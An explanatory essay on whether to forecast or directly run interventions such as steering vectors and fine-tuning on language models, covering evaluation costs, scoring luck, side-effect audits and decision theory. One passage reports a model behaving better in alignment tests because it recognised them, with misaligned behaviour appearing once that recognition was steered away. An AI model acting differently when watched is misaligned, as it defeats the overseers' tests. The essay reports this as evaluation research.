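# When to forecast an intervention's effect on a neural network and when to run it

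## Interventions on neural networks and the case for simply running them

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of values, called weights, which nobody writes by hand. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has billions of them. The model turns text into numbers and passes these through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies and combines its inputs according to its weights, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). The numbers computed inside the network along the way are its activations. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations exist only while the network processes a particular input.

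A training program feeds the network examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. For a language model, the first stage is pretraining, which takes a lot of text and computing. Fine-tuning is further, shorter training on a smaller set of examples, usually to turn a text predictor into an assistant or to change some habit of an existing one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, borrows a phrase from his co-founder Chris Olah to say that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the training conditions but then have to find out what the training produced, and they have no blueprint from which to read off the effect of a given change.

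### What a developer can change

From here on, an intervention means a deliberate change to a model, its inputs, its training or its release, meant to alter the model's behaviour. Editing the prompt, the text that the model receives, is the easiest kind. It takes seconds and leaves the weights unchanged. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) calls prompting the primary method by which people study and control language models. Changing activations while the model runs takes a little more work, and the change lasts only for that run. Researchers can switch off an internal component by setting its output to zero, which is called ablation, or steer the model by adding something to its activations.

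Fine-tuning changes the weights, though the old weights remain on disk, and takes anywhere from minutes on one chip to weeks on many. Changing the pretraining data, for instance by filtering out texts on a dangerous subject, takes far more computation, because the full effect appears only after someone has retrained the model from scratch. The last intervention, release, may cost little money, but it puts the model in front of strangers who will use it in ways no tester thought of. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall the copies.

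In *From Observation to Intervention*, which compares memory research on brains and on language models, Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026) object to calling all interventions "editing", since some are temporary and others last. The distinction matters a good deal to anyone deciding whether to try an intervention without first forecasting its effect.

### One intervention, and several ways to learn its effect

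Take a developer whose chat model is sycophantic: it agrees with what the user seems to believe, whether or not the user is right. One remedy is a steering vector, a direction added to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, describe the standard recipe. Collect pairs of texts with the same question, one ending in a sycophantic answer and the other in an answer that is not. Run the model on both and record the activations at some layer, a⁺ for the sycophantic text and a⁻ for its partner. The steering vector v is the average of a⁺ − a⁻ over all the pairs. Later, when the model is in use, add a multiple of v to the activations h at that layer:

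h ← h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards sycophancy and a negative one pushes it away.

The recipe leaves open which layer to use and how large α should be. Hundia and colleagues tried 22 layers and five strengths, so 110 combinations for each behaviour, and scored the steered model on multiple-choice questions every time. Each of the 110 is a candidate, one of the possible interventions among which somebody must choose, and each trial is a direct run: carrying out the intervention on the model concerned and measuring what happens. On Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model from Google, 54% of the answers to 50 test questions matched the sycophantic option before steering and 78% did so at the best layer. (All the strengths in the experiment were positive, so it made the model more sycophantic. A developer who wants the opposite flips the sign, and then needs a new run, because the result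 for +α is only a guess about −α.)

That guess is a forecast, a prediction of an intervention's effect made without carrying the intervention out. Forecasts often rest on a diagnostic, a measurement taken beforehand that is meant to indicate the effect. Hundia and colleagues use a diagnostic called d′, which measures how cleanly the sycophantic and non-sycophantic training texts separate along the steering direction. It is the distance between the averages of the two groups, divided by the typical spread within a group. If the averages lie 2 units apart and the spread is 0.65, d′ is about 3.1. The developer can compute it from activations already collected. Predicting from a layer's d′ of 3.1 that steering will work better there than at the other layers is a forecast. Ranking the 22 layers by d′ and trying only the top three is screening, and it takes 15 runs instead of 110.

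A proxy run falls between trying and predicting. The developer carries out the intervention on a smaller or cheaper model to predict its effect on the one that matters. The effect does not always carry over. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, found that training methods selected on small models still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported on another set of methods whose gains in small experiments vanished on production models.

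Steering directions can come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as well as from pairs of texts. An SAE is a second network that learns to reconstruct the first one's activations through a wider middle layer in which only a few units may be active at once. Researchers treat that middle layer as a dictionary of the model's concepts, as *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains. Each entry corresponds to a direction in the activations, called an SAE feature, which researchers can turn up or down like a steering vector. In 2024 Anthropic briefly offered a version of its model Claude with the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge turned far up, and its answers came back to the bridge whatever the question. But steering can work on some inputs and fail, or do something unintended, on others, as the same paper notes.

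The other term is rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how well one ordering matches another. Suppose a diagnostic puts four layers in the order A, B, C, D, and direct runs put them in the order B, A, C, D. The squared differences in rank add up to 2 (1 + 1 + 0 + 0). Multiplying that by 6, dividing by n(n² − 1), which is 60 for four layers, and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.8, a high correlation even though the diagnostic's first choice was the wrong layer. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) quotes rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.92 from work by Billa, who predicted the best steering layer from how often a decoder applied to a layer's activations already gives the correct word.

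### Why not just run it?

In most fields that study causes, nobody has this option. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gives the classic statement of the difficulty. Let Y_t(u) be the outcome for some unit u (a patient, a pupil, a plot of land) under a treatment t, and Y_c(u) the outcome for the same unit under the alternative c. The effect of the treatment on that unit is

Y_t(u) − Y_c(u)

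and nobody can observe both terms. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. *Problem of causal inference*, a textbook chapter, illustrates it with a patient, Joyce, who would live another four years on the standard treatment and one year after a new operation. Her doctors will see one of these numbers. Economists are no better off, as no country goes through the same decade twice, once with a tax cut and once without.

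Holland describes two ways around the problem. Statisticians assign many units to t or c at random and compare the averages. This gives an average effect, which Holland notes may be irrelevant to the one unit you care about if effects vary a lot. Laboratory scientists instead assume either that a device responds today as it did yesterday and the first test did not alter it, or that two specimens are interchangeable. Holland insists that these assumptions are untestable, even when careful preparation makes specimens look identical.

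With a neural network, one can more or less observe both terms of Holland's subtraction, the outcome with steering and the outcome without it, for each question on the developer's list. The weights are a file, so the developer can make a second unit that is identical bit for bit, and reloading the file after a test removes every trace of the test. The network also has no hidden randomness. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats it as a deterministic causal model in which the input and the intervention determine every activation and the output. Two runs that differ only in the steering therefore give the developer what John Stuart Mill asked for in 1843, two instances with "every circumstance in common save one".

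In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah listed ways in which artificial networks are easier to study than brains. Researchers can record every neuron's response to any number of inputs, without recording noise, and can return to the same neurons later. They can switch neurons off or set them to chosen values without surgery, and colleagues elsewhere can study an identical model. An attendee of Olah's keynote at a neuroscience conference doubted that this point won over the audience but accepted it in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), writing that one can freeze a language model, reset it, and run orders of magnitude more tests than any graduate student could run on mice. *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* (2026), a neuroscience paper, likewise calls artificial networks "fully observable" and "fully malleable".

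None of these writers concludes that forecasting is a waste of time, but they come close. In its strongest form, the argument is that a direct run gives the developer the effect they want to know, while a forecast gives it with an error of unknown size. The obvious way to measure that error is to do the run, and then the forecast adds nothing. Even a forecasting method with a good record has that record only because of earlier direct runs.

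Such errors do occur on Llama-3.1-8B, another of the models that Hundia and colleagues tested. Without steering, 86% of its answers were sycophantic. Steering at the layer with the highest d′ moved this the wrong way, to 82%, while the best layer in the full sweep reached 88%. These gaps come to two or three questions out of 50, too few to support a strong conclusion. Still, a developer who had trusted the diagnostic and skipped the test would not have known about the drop. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports a larger error. They had predicted that classifiers built on SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but testing showed that this was largely false. The team now recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting and steering, on a task that gives empirical feedback.

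Side effects, meaning changes in behaviour other than the intended one, strengthen the case for running an intervention. A forecast about sycophancy covers only sycophancy, but a developer who runs the intervention can also test the altered copy on arithmetic, refusals, or anything else they think to check. These checks matter because, according to Salehjahromi and colleagues, nobody can yet edit one association in a model and guarantee that there will be no unintended effects.

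The argument for simply running interventions also applies to heavier ones than steering. Chen and colleagues set AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including sycophancy and deception. An agent proposed a fine-tuning method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, got a score, and tried again, at roughly $4 an hour for the agent's own computing. A check on general ability excluded methods that damaged the model. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers. These ideas amount to forecasts of what would work, since the researchers could not revise them after seeing a result. The agents' best method beat the researchers' best on all seven problems for which the researchers had offered ideas. Chen and colleagues admit that the comparison was uneven, because the agents could iterate and because the winning score is the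 highest of some 150 noisy ones, so it overstates how well the method works. But the agents' ability to try so many methods is also a reason to favour direct runs, since someone who can try 150 methods has less need to predict whether any one of them will work.

One technical objection is that networks do not in practice return identical outputs for identical inputs. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a fix that Thinking Machines Lab published in 2025, which gave bit-identical outputs over 1,000 runs but made the model considerably slower. According to *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), two programs for serving language models, vLLM and SGLang, now implement this approach.

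### What the argument takes for granted

The argument for simply running an intervention holds only if each run takes little compute, as when scoring a steered model on 50 multiple-choice questions. If each run is a full pretraining, the developer can do very few and must choose which ones without trying them all.

Running an intervention to learn its effect also makes sense only if the run can be undone. Reloading the old weights undoes both steering and fine-tuning, at least while the altered model stays in the laboratory. A public release of the weights can't be undone, so any harm it reveals will already have happened.

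Running every candidate intervention is also practical only when there are few of them. A hundred and ten is few enough, but a dictionary of 10,000 SAE features has almost 50 million pairs that could be adjusted together. Most of those pairs will never be run, so researchers need another way to choose which ones to run.

Finally, the test has to show the behaviour that matters. If that behaviour is very rare, or does not appear under test conditions, the run accurately measures something else. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved accordingly. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. Lee and colleagues hope that a good enough understanding of a model's internals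 could expose such weaknesses before they show in behaviour, though they acknowledge that many current methods fall short of the standard this requires. Finding the 8% rate did take another intervention and another run, but someone first had to suspect that the 0% was wrong.

Even the sycophancy example, which easily meets the other conditions, may not meet this one. The developer's users have conversations with the model, and Hundia and colleagues warn that conclusions from single-letter answers to multiple-choice questions do not necessarily carry over to free text. The developer may therefore still not know the intervention's effect in conversation after 110 runs, even though the runs take little compute and are reversible and exactly repeatable.

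## What a direct run costs and what it measures

Testing the steered model in conversation takes more work per run. A program can check a multiple-choice letter against a key, but a person or another model has to read a free-text answer. When Hundia and colleagues repeated their experiment with free text, the model answered 32 validation prompts at every setting, and GPT-4o-mini graded each answer twice, once for the behaviour and once for fluency. They needed the fluency grade because strong steering often turns the output into gibberish, which a grader can mistake for hallucination, one of the five behaviours they were trying to produce. With 110 settings, that makes 3,520 answers and 7,040 grades for one behaviour in one model.

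### Pricing a run in full

If K is the number of candidates, R the number of times the developer runs each one, and m the number of grades per run, the whole bill is

K × R × (compute per run + m × price of a grade) + side-effect checks + writing the test

The first term is small for the sycophancy sweep. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) prices an hour on an H100, a common data-centre chip, at $2.50, so if each run takes ten minutes, 110 runs cost about $46. *TraceBench* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, and MiniMax M2.7 at $0.30 and $1.20. If each grade requires reading 1,000 tokens and writing 100, all 7,040 grades cost about $53 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $3 with MiniMax M2.7.

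Agents, models that work through long tasks with tools, cost far more to test. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, costs several hundred dollars with a frontier model, and a pass over a related benchmark can cost more than $2,200. A team tuning an agent pays this again after every modification. At $500 a pass, a sweep of 110 settings would cost $55,000 with one run per setting (R = 1). One run is often too few for agents. Hugging Face cites a case where performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed consistently over eight runs. Running a well-known comparison of nine models on nine benchmarks eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

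Grading an agent's work can cost more than producing it. In PaperBench, where agents try to replicate machine-learning papers, an attempt at one paper costs about $400. Grading that attempt costs $66 with a small model and about $830 with a stronger one. Writing the test may cost even more if it requires human experts. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates, with low-to-medium confidence, that GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations, cost at least $566,000. The estimate assumes five reviews per task at 109 minutes each.

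Direct runs also take time. Extra chips shorten a sweep because its runs can go in parallel, but they don't help when each trial depends on the result of the last. MLE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents enter data-science competitions, allows 24 hours per attempt, so ten rounds of revision could take ten days. Some safety testers don't have that long. They told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that they now sometimes get days with a model before its release, where they used to get weeks.

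One way to save is to use fewer test items. Hugging Face reports that on fixed question sets, evaluators have cut computation 100- to 200-fold and kept nearly the same ranking of models. For agents the saving is at most about 3.5-fold, and for benchmarks that involve training a model there is no general method. (Even the large saving may not carry over to a steering sweep, because 110 settings of the same method are probably harder to tell apart than different models.)

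### Luck in the scores

Fifty questions leave a lot of room for luck. Let p be a setting's true accuracy, the share it would get right over an endless supply of similar questions. Its score on n questions typically misses p by the standard error

√(p(1 − p)/n)

which for p = 0.8 and n = 50 is √(0.16/50), or about 0.057. A setting that scores 0.8 could easily have a true accuracy of 0.7 or 0.9.

Picking the best of many settings makes this worse. If all 110 settings had a true accuracy of exactly 0.8, each would have a 1.8% chance of getting 46 or more of its 50 questions right, so about two would do so by luck. With independent, normally distributed errors, the best of 110 scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the true accuracy, which is 0.14 here. (An exact binomial calculation gives 0.13.) The developer would then report an accuracy of 93% or 94% for a setting whose true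 accuracy is 80%.

Testing the chosen setting on new questions removes this bias. The score of setting i is μᵢ + Zᵢ, where μᵢ is its true accuracy and Zᵢ is its luck on the questions used to compare settings. For any setting fixed in advance, Zᵢ averages zero. But the developer picks the setting with the highest score, and good luck helps a setting score highest, so the chosen setting's Z averages more than zero. On new questions, that setting gets a new Z, which averages zero because it did not affect the choice. Hundia and colleagues, for example, chose layers and strengths on 50 validation questions and reported accuracy on 50 others.

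The figure of 0.14 is close to an upper limit, because it assumes that every setting gets its own 50 questions. If all settings answer the same 50, an easy set raises all the scores together and has less influence on which one wins. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) compares the two designs on eight configurations of a small language model, using 64 questions in total. When each configuration got eight questions of its own, the winner's score was 18.9 points too high on average. When all eight configurations answered the same 64, it was 3.1 points too high. Part of that improvement comes from each configuration answering 64 questions instead of eight.

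Developers who repeatedly reuse the same small set of questions still get badly inflated scores. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) let Qwen models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds and keep any version that scored better on a fixed set of questions. The final score exceeded accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

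Published error bars may not show the problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small, which would make the real ones 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models question by question instead of by their averages, which requires no extra runs. If two settings both score 0.8 on the same 50 questions, and one is right and the other wrong on five of them, the standard error of the difference is 0.045, compared with 0.08 if the two scores are treated as unrelated.

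### The wrong measure

More questions don't help if the score leaves out something the developer cares about. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested a kind of intervention that aims to make models better at maths in many languages. The theory behind it is that the language-specific part of a model's activations gets in the way of reasoning. The intervention therefore finds a small set of directions U along which activations differ between languages, removes part of the activation along them in the middle layers,

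h ← h − λUUᵀh

and amplifies it again near the output, where the model has to produce the right language. Punglia and colleagues tried 37 configurations on Qwen2.5-7B, using 250 school maths problems in eleven languages. They checked whether each answer was correct and whether it was in the language of the problem.

| Configuration | Correct | In the right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 62.8% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
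| Highest accuracy | 65.8% | 80.6% | 53.8% |
| Highest share with both | 64.5% | 99.3% | 64.2% |

A developer who looked only at the first column would pick the second configuration and lose almost nine points on the task that users set. Twelve of the 37 configurations raised accuracy, but only three raised the share of answers that met both conditions. Punglia and colleagues acknowledge that even the 1.6-point gain in the bottom row needs confirmation on new problems, because they used the same benchmark to pick that configuration and to score it.

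They also got a similar effect without changing the activations. They kept each problem in its own language but put the prompt's worked examples and answer cue into Chinese. Averaged over nine other languages, accuracy rose by 3.4 points and the share of answers in the right language fell by 95 points. The accuracy gain from editing activations may therefore come from pushing the model into a language it handles better. With another model, GLM-Z1, they used English examples and told the model to answer in the language of the problem. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 74.6%, and the share of answers in the right language from 94.5% to 97.0%.

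A system can also earn credit on a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. According to Hugging Face, an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline customer-service tasks in the original version of one benchmark. Lee and colleagues recall popular tests of whether one sentence follows from another, where models could often answer correctly after seeing only one of the two.

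### Activations that no input produces

Editing activations can put a network into a state that no ordinary input would produce. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) checked three common methods: adding the average difference between two groups of activations (as the steering vector does), replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them, and swapping parts of the activations between inputs. All three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

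Swapping coordinates between two natural activations can produce one that isn't natural. Suppose a layer has two units and its natural activations fill a disc of radius r around zero. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which lies r√2 from the centre, outside the disc.

Often this is harmless. If ψ is everything the network computes after the edited layer, a displacement v doesn't change behaviour when ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for all the activations x in question. For example, later layers might use only the sign of a number, so moving it from 2 to 7 would change nothing, even if it never normally reaches 7. Grant and colleagues add that whether a displacement is harmless depends on the claim a researcher wants to make. A displacement with no effect on the output can still change the activations in the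 layers in between, and so mislead someone studying those layers.

The harmful cases come from parts of the network that natural inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues built a tiny network that sorts inputs into classes A and B, and added the average difference between the classes to the B inputs. The network then classified them as A, the intended result. But for one of the two B inputs, the result came entirely from a unit that is inactive for every natural A input, so the experiment misrepresented how the network recognises A. In an extended version, the same edit seems harmless in some contexts but changes the answer to a third class, C, in others. Finding every such failure would require testing every context, which Grant and colleagues call infeasible in practice.

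These toy networks show that the problem can occur, but not how often it occurs in a large model. The problem also matters less to a developer than to a researcher. If the developer ships the model with the steering vector switched on, the model will have the same unnatural activations in use as it had in the test, and the run is a fair guide to the contexts it included. The run is misleading if the developer treats it as evidence about how the unsteered model works, or if users bring contexts that the test lacked.

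### Side effects that nobody looked for

After steering a model, a developer can check for side effects that come to mind, such as changes in arithmetic or refusals. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau et al., 2026) describes a pipeline that searches for changes without being told which ones to look for. It groups a large set of prompts by topic and has the original and altered models answer the same prompts. For each group, a strong language model reads about 20 answers from each model and writes a short hypothesis about how the two differ. A cheaper model then receives the hypothesis and a new answer, without knowing which model wrote it, and rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits one model or the other. The pipeline keeps the hypothesis if these ratings separate the two models better than chance, after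 a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. Finally, a language model summarises the remaining hypotheses into themes.

To test their pipeline, Pope and colleagues prompted a model to have one of 36 known traits, such as an interest in music or a belief in Hinduism. The pipeline identified the trait in every run, even though they counted only prompts about other traits. On average, 65% of those prompt groups revealed it. They then tested three real interventions on three sets of prompts: statements about personality and values (Persona), openings of sentences from Wikipedia (BOLD), and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The table gives the average number of hypotheses that survived.

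| Intervention | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts in the weights | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

By the usual measures, the ten factual edits worked. Accuracy on the new facts rose from 36% to 98%, and a yes-or-no personality test showed almost no change. In free text, though, the edited model repeatedly brought up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. One of the edits had made Tirana, the Albanian capital, the answer to a question about where a man called Abel Seyler lived when he died. The model also became more willing to justify harm or deception, which would have been hard to predict from ten edits to trivia.

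Side effects can also be beneficial. The model trained on another's reasoning stayed on the subject better and rejected harmful ideas more consistently. The unlearning model left sentences unfinished or got facts wrong slightly more often. A surviving hypothesis helps to tell two models apart, but parts of it may be inaccurate. The pipeline finds only behaviours that its prompts bring out, and because it samples typical answers, it can miss behaviours too rare to show up in a test of this size.

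### What better runs cost

More careful direct runs would fix most of these faults, and some of the fixes are easy. For example, a program can identify the language of an answer with almost no compute, once somebody has thought to check it. Greater precision takes more compute, because halving the standard error takes four times the questions. To reduce it from 0.057 to 0.01, the developer needs 1,600 questions per setting, 32 times as many. The developer can save compute by screening all 110 settings on the same small set of questions and using the large set only for a few finalists.

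Checking for side effects raises the cost of a direct run. Pope and colleagues paid about $0.09 in fees per hypothesis, so the 200 hypotheses for one intervention cost $15 to $20. They also generated at least 16,000 texts for each intervention and prompt set, or 48,000 per intervention across all three sets. By comparison, the entire free-text sweep of 110 settings needs 3,520 answers. Auditing all 110 settings would cost about $2,000 in fees and require more than five million texts. A developer will therefore audit only the setting chosen from the sweep, so side effects will not have influenced the choice.

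Grant and colleagues suggest addressing unnatural activations with larger test sets and a training penalty that keeps edited activations close to natural ones. The penalty reduced the divergence in a 7-billion-parameter model without hurting accuracy, but they say it can't guarantee that no hidden pathway remains. More runs also do little to solve the problem of models behaving differently when tested.

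Forecasts share most of these faults. Like a test of maths accuracy, a forecast of it doesn't measure the language of the answer. The forecast also produces no answers in which someone might notice the switch, so it is worse at revealing unexpected side effects. Unnatural activations are a problem for forecasts too. Hundia and colleagues compute d′ from activations recorded before any steering, so d′ contains no information about pathways that only steering switches on, whereas a run includes their effects on every input it tests.

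Luck is the one fault that a forecast partly avoids. A setting can't get a high d′ by being lucky on the 50 validation questions, because d′ doesn't use them. It does have some noise from the 300 examples used to compute it. But choosing the candidate with the best forecast brings back the winner's bias in another form. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model predicts accurately on randomised past data and the analysts split their samples properly. Yet the model's top-ranked option achieves nothing, even though its predicted result is close to the best possible. Picking the top prediction selects an option from the region where the model is most wrong. More data of the old kind doesn't reveal the error, but running the chosen intervention and scoring it on fresh questions does.

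## Calculating whether a forecast is worth making

A forecast can be wrong fairly often and still save money if it spares the developer enough costly runs. In the 1960s, decision theorists worked out how to calculate whether a particular forecast does so.

### What a measurement is worth

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, start from the choice a person would make without taking the measurement. For each possible result, they ask what the person would choose after seeing it and how much better that choice would be than the original one. A result that leaves the choice unchanged is worth nothing. The value of information is the expected improvement across all possible results. Subtracting the cost of the measurement gives what they call the expected net gain, and the measurement is worth making if that is positive.

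Ronald Howard developed the idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966; reprinted in Howard and Matheson, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, 1984). He objected that the amount of information in Claude Shannon's theory depends only on probabilities. If losing all your money on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper are equally likely, news of either carries the same amount of information. A diagnostic's rank correlation is limited in the same way because it ignores the consequences of a wrong choice.

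Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. The company's own cost could be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2. Its best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. If a clairvoyant told the company its own cost, its expected profit would rise by 1/96. If the clairvoyant told it the rival bid instead, its expected profit would rise by 27/96. The rival bid has only twice the range, but knowing it helps the company much more because the company can then bid just below it or stay out. No study of the company's cost can be worth more than 1/96, since it can't reveal more than the clairvoyant would.

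Howard and Matheson note that Matheson later extended the method to further analysis and computation. That covers forecasts such as the one from d′.

### The break-even cost of a run

Suppose a developer has one candidate intervention, which works with probability p. It brings a benefit B if it works and nothing if it fails. A direct run takes resources worth C and shows whether the candidate works. Running it without a forecast is worth pB − C on average.

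A forecast costs c. It flags a share s of the interventions that work and rejects a share t of those that fail. If the developer runs only what the forecast flags, the average result is

psB − C[ps + (1 − p)(1 − t)] − c

where the square bracket is the chance that the run goes ahead. Comparing the two expressions, forecasting first beats always running when

C[p(1 − s) + (1 − p)t] > p(1 − s)B + c

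The bracket is now the chance that the forecast rejects the candidate, so the left side is the average saving from skipped runs. The right side is the average benefit lost by rejecting interventions that would have worked, plus the resources used to make the forecast.

Suppose p = 0.1, s = t = 0.8, B = $1,000 and c = $1. Forecasting first rules out 74% of candidates. Some of those would have worked, and they make up 2% of all candidates, so missing them loses an average of $20 per candidate. Adding the $1 cost of the forecast, forecasting first is worthwhile if 0.74C is more than $21, which means a run must cost more than about $28. If a run costs $100, forecasting first gains an average of $53 per candidate. If a run costs $1, it loses about $20 per candidate, because skipping runs saves an average of only $0.74.

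At $1 a run, the $20 loss comes from skipping every candidate the forecast rejects. A rejected candidate still has a 2.7% chance of working (0.02/0.74), which is worth $27, and the run costs $1. A developer who did this sum would run it anyway and lose only the $1 spent on the forecast. Evidence shouldn't make a decision worse, and *Sequential Decisions*, a set of lecture notes, states the theorem that if you can observe an experiment for free before deciding, and it might change your decision, you should wait for it. But this forecast costs $1, and even a perfect one would save only 90 cents on average, by sparing the developer the nine runs in ten that fail.

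When a run costs more than $100, pB − C is negative and dropping the candidate is better than always running it, so forecasting should be compared with dropping. Forecasting first is worth 79 − 0.26C more than dropping the candidate, which stays positive up to a run cost of about $304. The forecast is therefore worth making for runs that cost between $28 and $304. It is worth most at $100, where running the candidate without a forecast and dropping it have the same expected value.

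A ten-minute steering run on one chip costs about 42 cents, far below this range. A $500 pass over an agent benchmark is above the range, so it isn't worth running, with or without a forecast, unless the benefit is larger. With B at $10,000, the range becomes $272 to about $3,070, and forecasting before a $500 pass gains $169 per candidate.

### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their original values, with B at $1,000.

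| Input changed | Forecast pays from C = | up to C = |
|---|---|---|
| None | $28 | $304 |
| s = 0.5 | $66 | $213 |
| s = 0.95 | $8 | $342 |
| t = 0.5 | $45 | $149 |
| t = 0.95 | $24 | $632 |
| p = 0.01 | $4 | $34 |
| p = 0.5 | $202 | $798 |

When runs are cheap, catching the interventions that work matters far more than rejecting the ones that fail. Raising s to 0.95 lowers the break-even cost from $28 to $8, while the same improvement in t lowers it only to $24. When runs are expensive, rejecting the failures matters more, because every false flag wastes a run.

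*When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes* (Li, Namkoong and Scheinfeld, 2026) describes a similar asymmetry in small pilot trials that decide whether a treatment gets a larger trial. If the larger trial is big and representative enough, it filters out the harmful treatments that the pilot let through, but a good treatment that the pilot rejected never reaches it. The paper's model assigns no cost to the larger trial, so it corresponds to the end of the table where running the intervention takes few resources.

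The prior chance p matters as much as s, and in practice it probably varies more. If the forecast costs next to nothing, the break-even C, as a fraction of B, equals the chance that a rejected candidate would have worked. The odds of that are

p/(1 − p) × (1 − s)/t

Halving the prior odds therefore helps the forecast as much as halving the share of good interventions it misses. Halving the misses may take years of research, but p can be a hundred times higher for a fix that an experienced engineer has picked out than for a direction drawn at random from a dictionary of thousands. For the engineer's fix, with an even chance of working, this forecast is worth consulting only if a run costs at least a fifth of the benefit.

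### Which candidate to run first

With several candidates of which only one will be used, the developer also has to decide on an order. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved this problem in terms of closed boxes. Each box holds an unknown reward x and costs C to open. Pandora may open as many as she likes, one at a time, and keeps the best reward she has found. Weitzman gives each box a reservation price z, defined (if there are no delays) by

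C = E[max(x − z, 0)]

where E stands for the average over the possible rewards. If Pandora already held a reward of z, opening the box would on average bring exactly what it cost. The best policy is to open the box with the highest reservation price, then the next highest, and to stop once the best reward so far exceeds the reservation price of every closed box. Each price depends only on its own box, so adding a candidate doesn't disturb the rest of the ranking.

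For a box that holds either B or nothing, the reservation price is B − C/p. If all the candidates would bring the same benefit, the developer should therefore run them in order of p/C, the chance of success per dollar, highest first. Say a prompt edit costs $1 to test and has a 10% chance of working, and a fine-tuning run costs $100 and has a 60% chance. Either order has a 64% chance of finding one that works, but starting with the prompt edit costs $91 on average, compared with $100.40 for starting with the fine-tuning run.

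Long shots can deserve an early place even when they aren't cheap. Weitzman's example has two research projects, of which a firm will use only one. Alpha costs 15 and saves the firm either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and saves 240 with probability 0.2, otherwise nothing. Alpha is cheaper and safer and has the higher average, yet omega should go first. Without the interest and delays that Weitzman includes, the reservation prices are 70 for alpha and 140 for omega. *Recent Developments in Pandora’s Box Problem* (2023) explains why: a firm that opens alpha first will want to open omega next whatever it finds, so it always pays for both. A firm that starts with omega and finds 240 can stop. Starting with omega is worth 78 on average, against 75 for starting with alpha. (Interest and delays narrow this to 56.3 against 55.9.)

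A forecast affects this calculation by changing p, the chance that a candidate works. In the earlier example, p is 31% for a flagged candidate, 2.7% for a rejected one, and 10% for one without a forecast. If a run costs $20, their reservation prices are $935, $260 and $800. The developer should run the rejected candidate last, but it is still worth running if the others fail.

### Shipping without a run

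Weitzman's Pandora may not take a box without opening it. The calculation for a single candidate assumed the same, since the benefit came only after a run. But a developer can ship a new prompt or a steering vector untested. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora’s box*, adds this option. Each box now has a second cutoff, the backup value b, defined by

C = E[max(b − x, 0)]

A person with a single box should take it unopened if what they already have is worth less than b, leave it alone if what they have is worth more than z, and pay to look inside only if the value of what they have is between b and z.

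Suppose the current version of a product has a value of 0, and a new prompt would raise that by 10 with probability 0.9 or lower it by 20 with probability 0.1. If a test costs 1, then b is −10 and z is about 8.9. The current version's value lies between them, so the developer should test. The test prevents an average loss of 2 (a tenth of 20), so if it cost 3, the developer should ship the prompt untested. The test would be worth more if the bad outcome were worse, and perhaps much more if the loss were irreversible.

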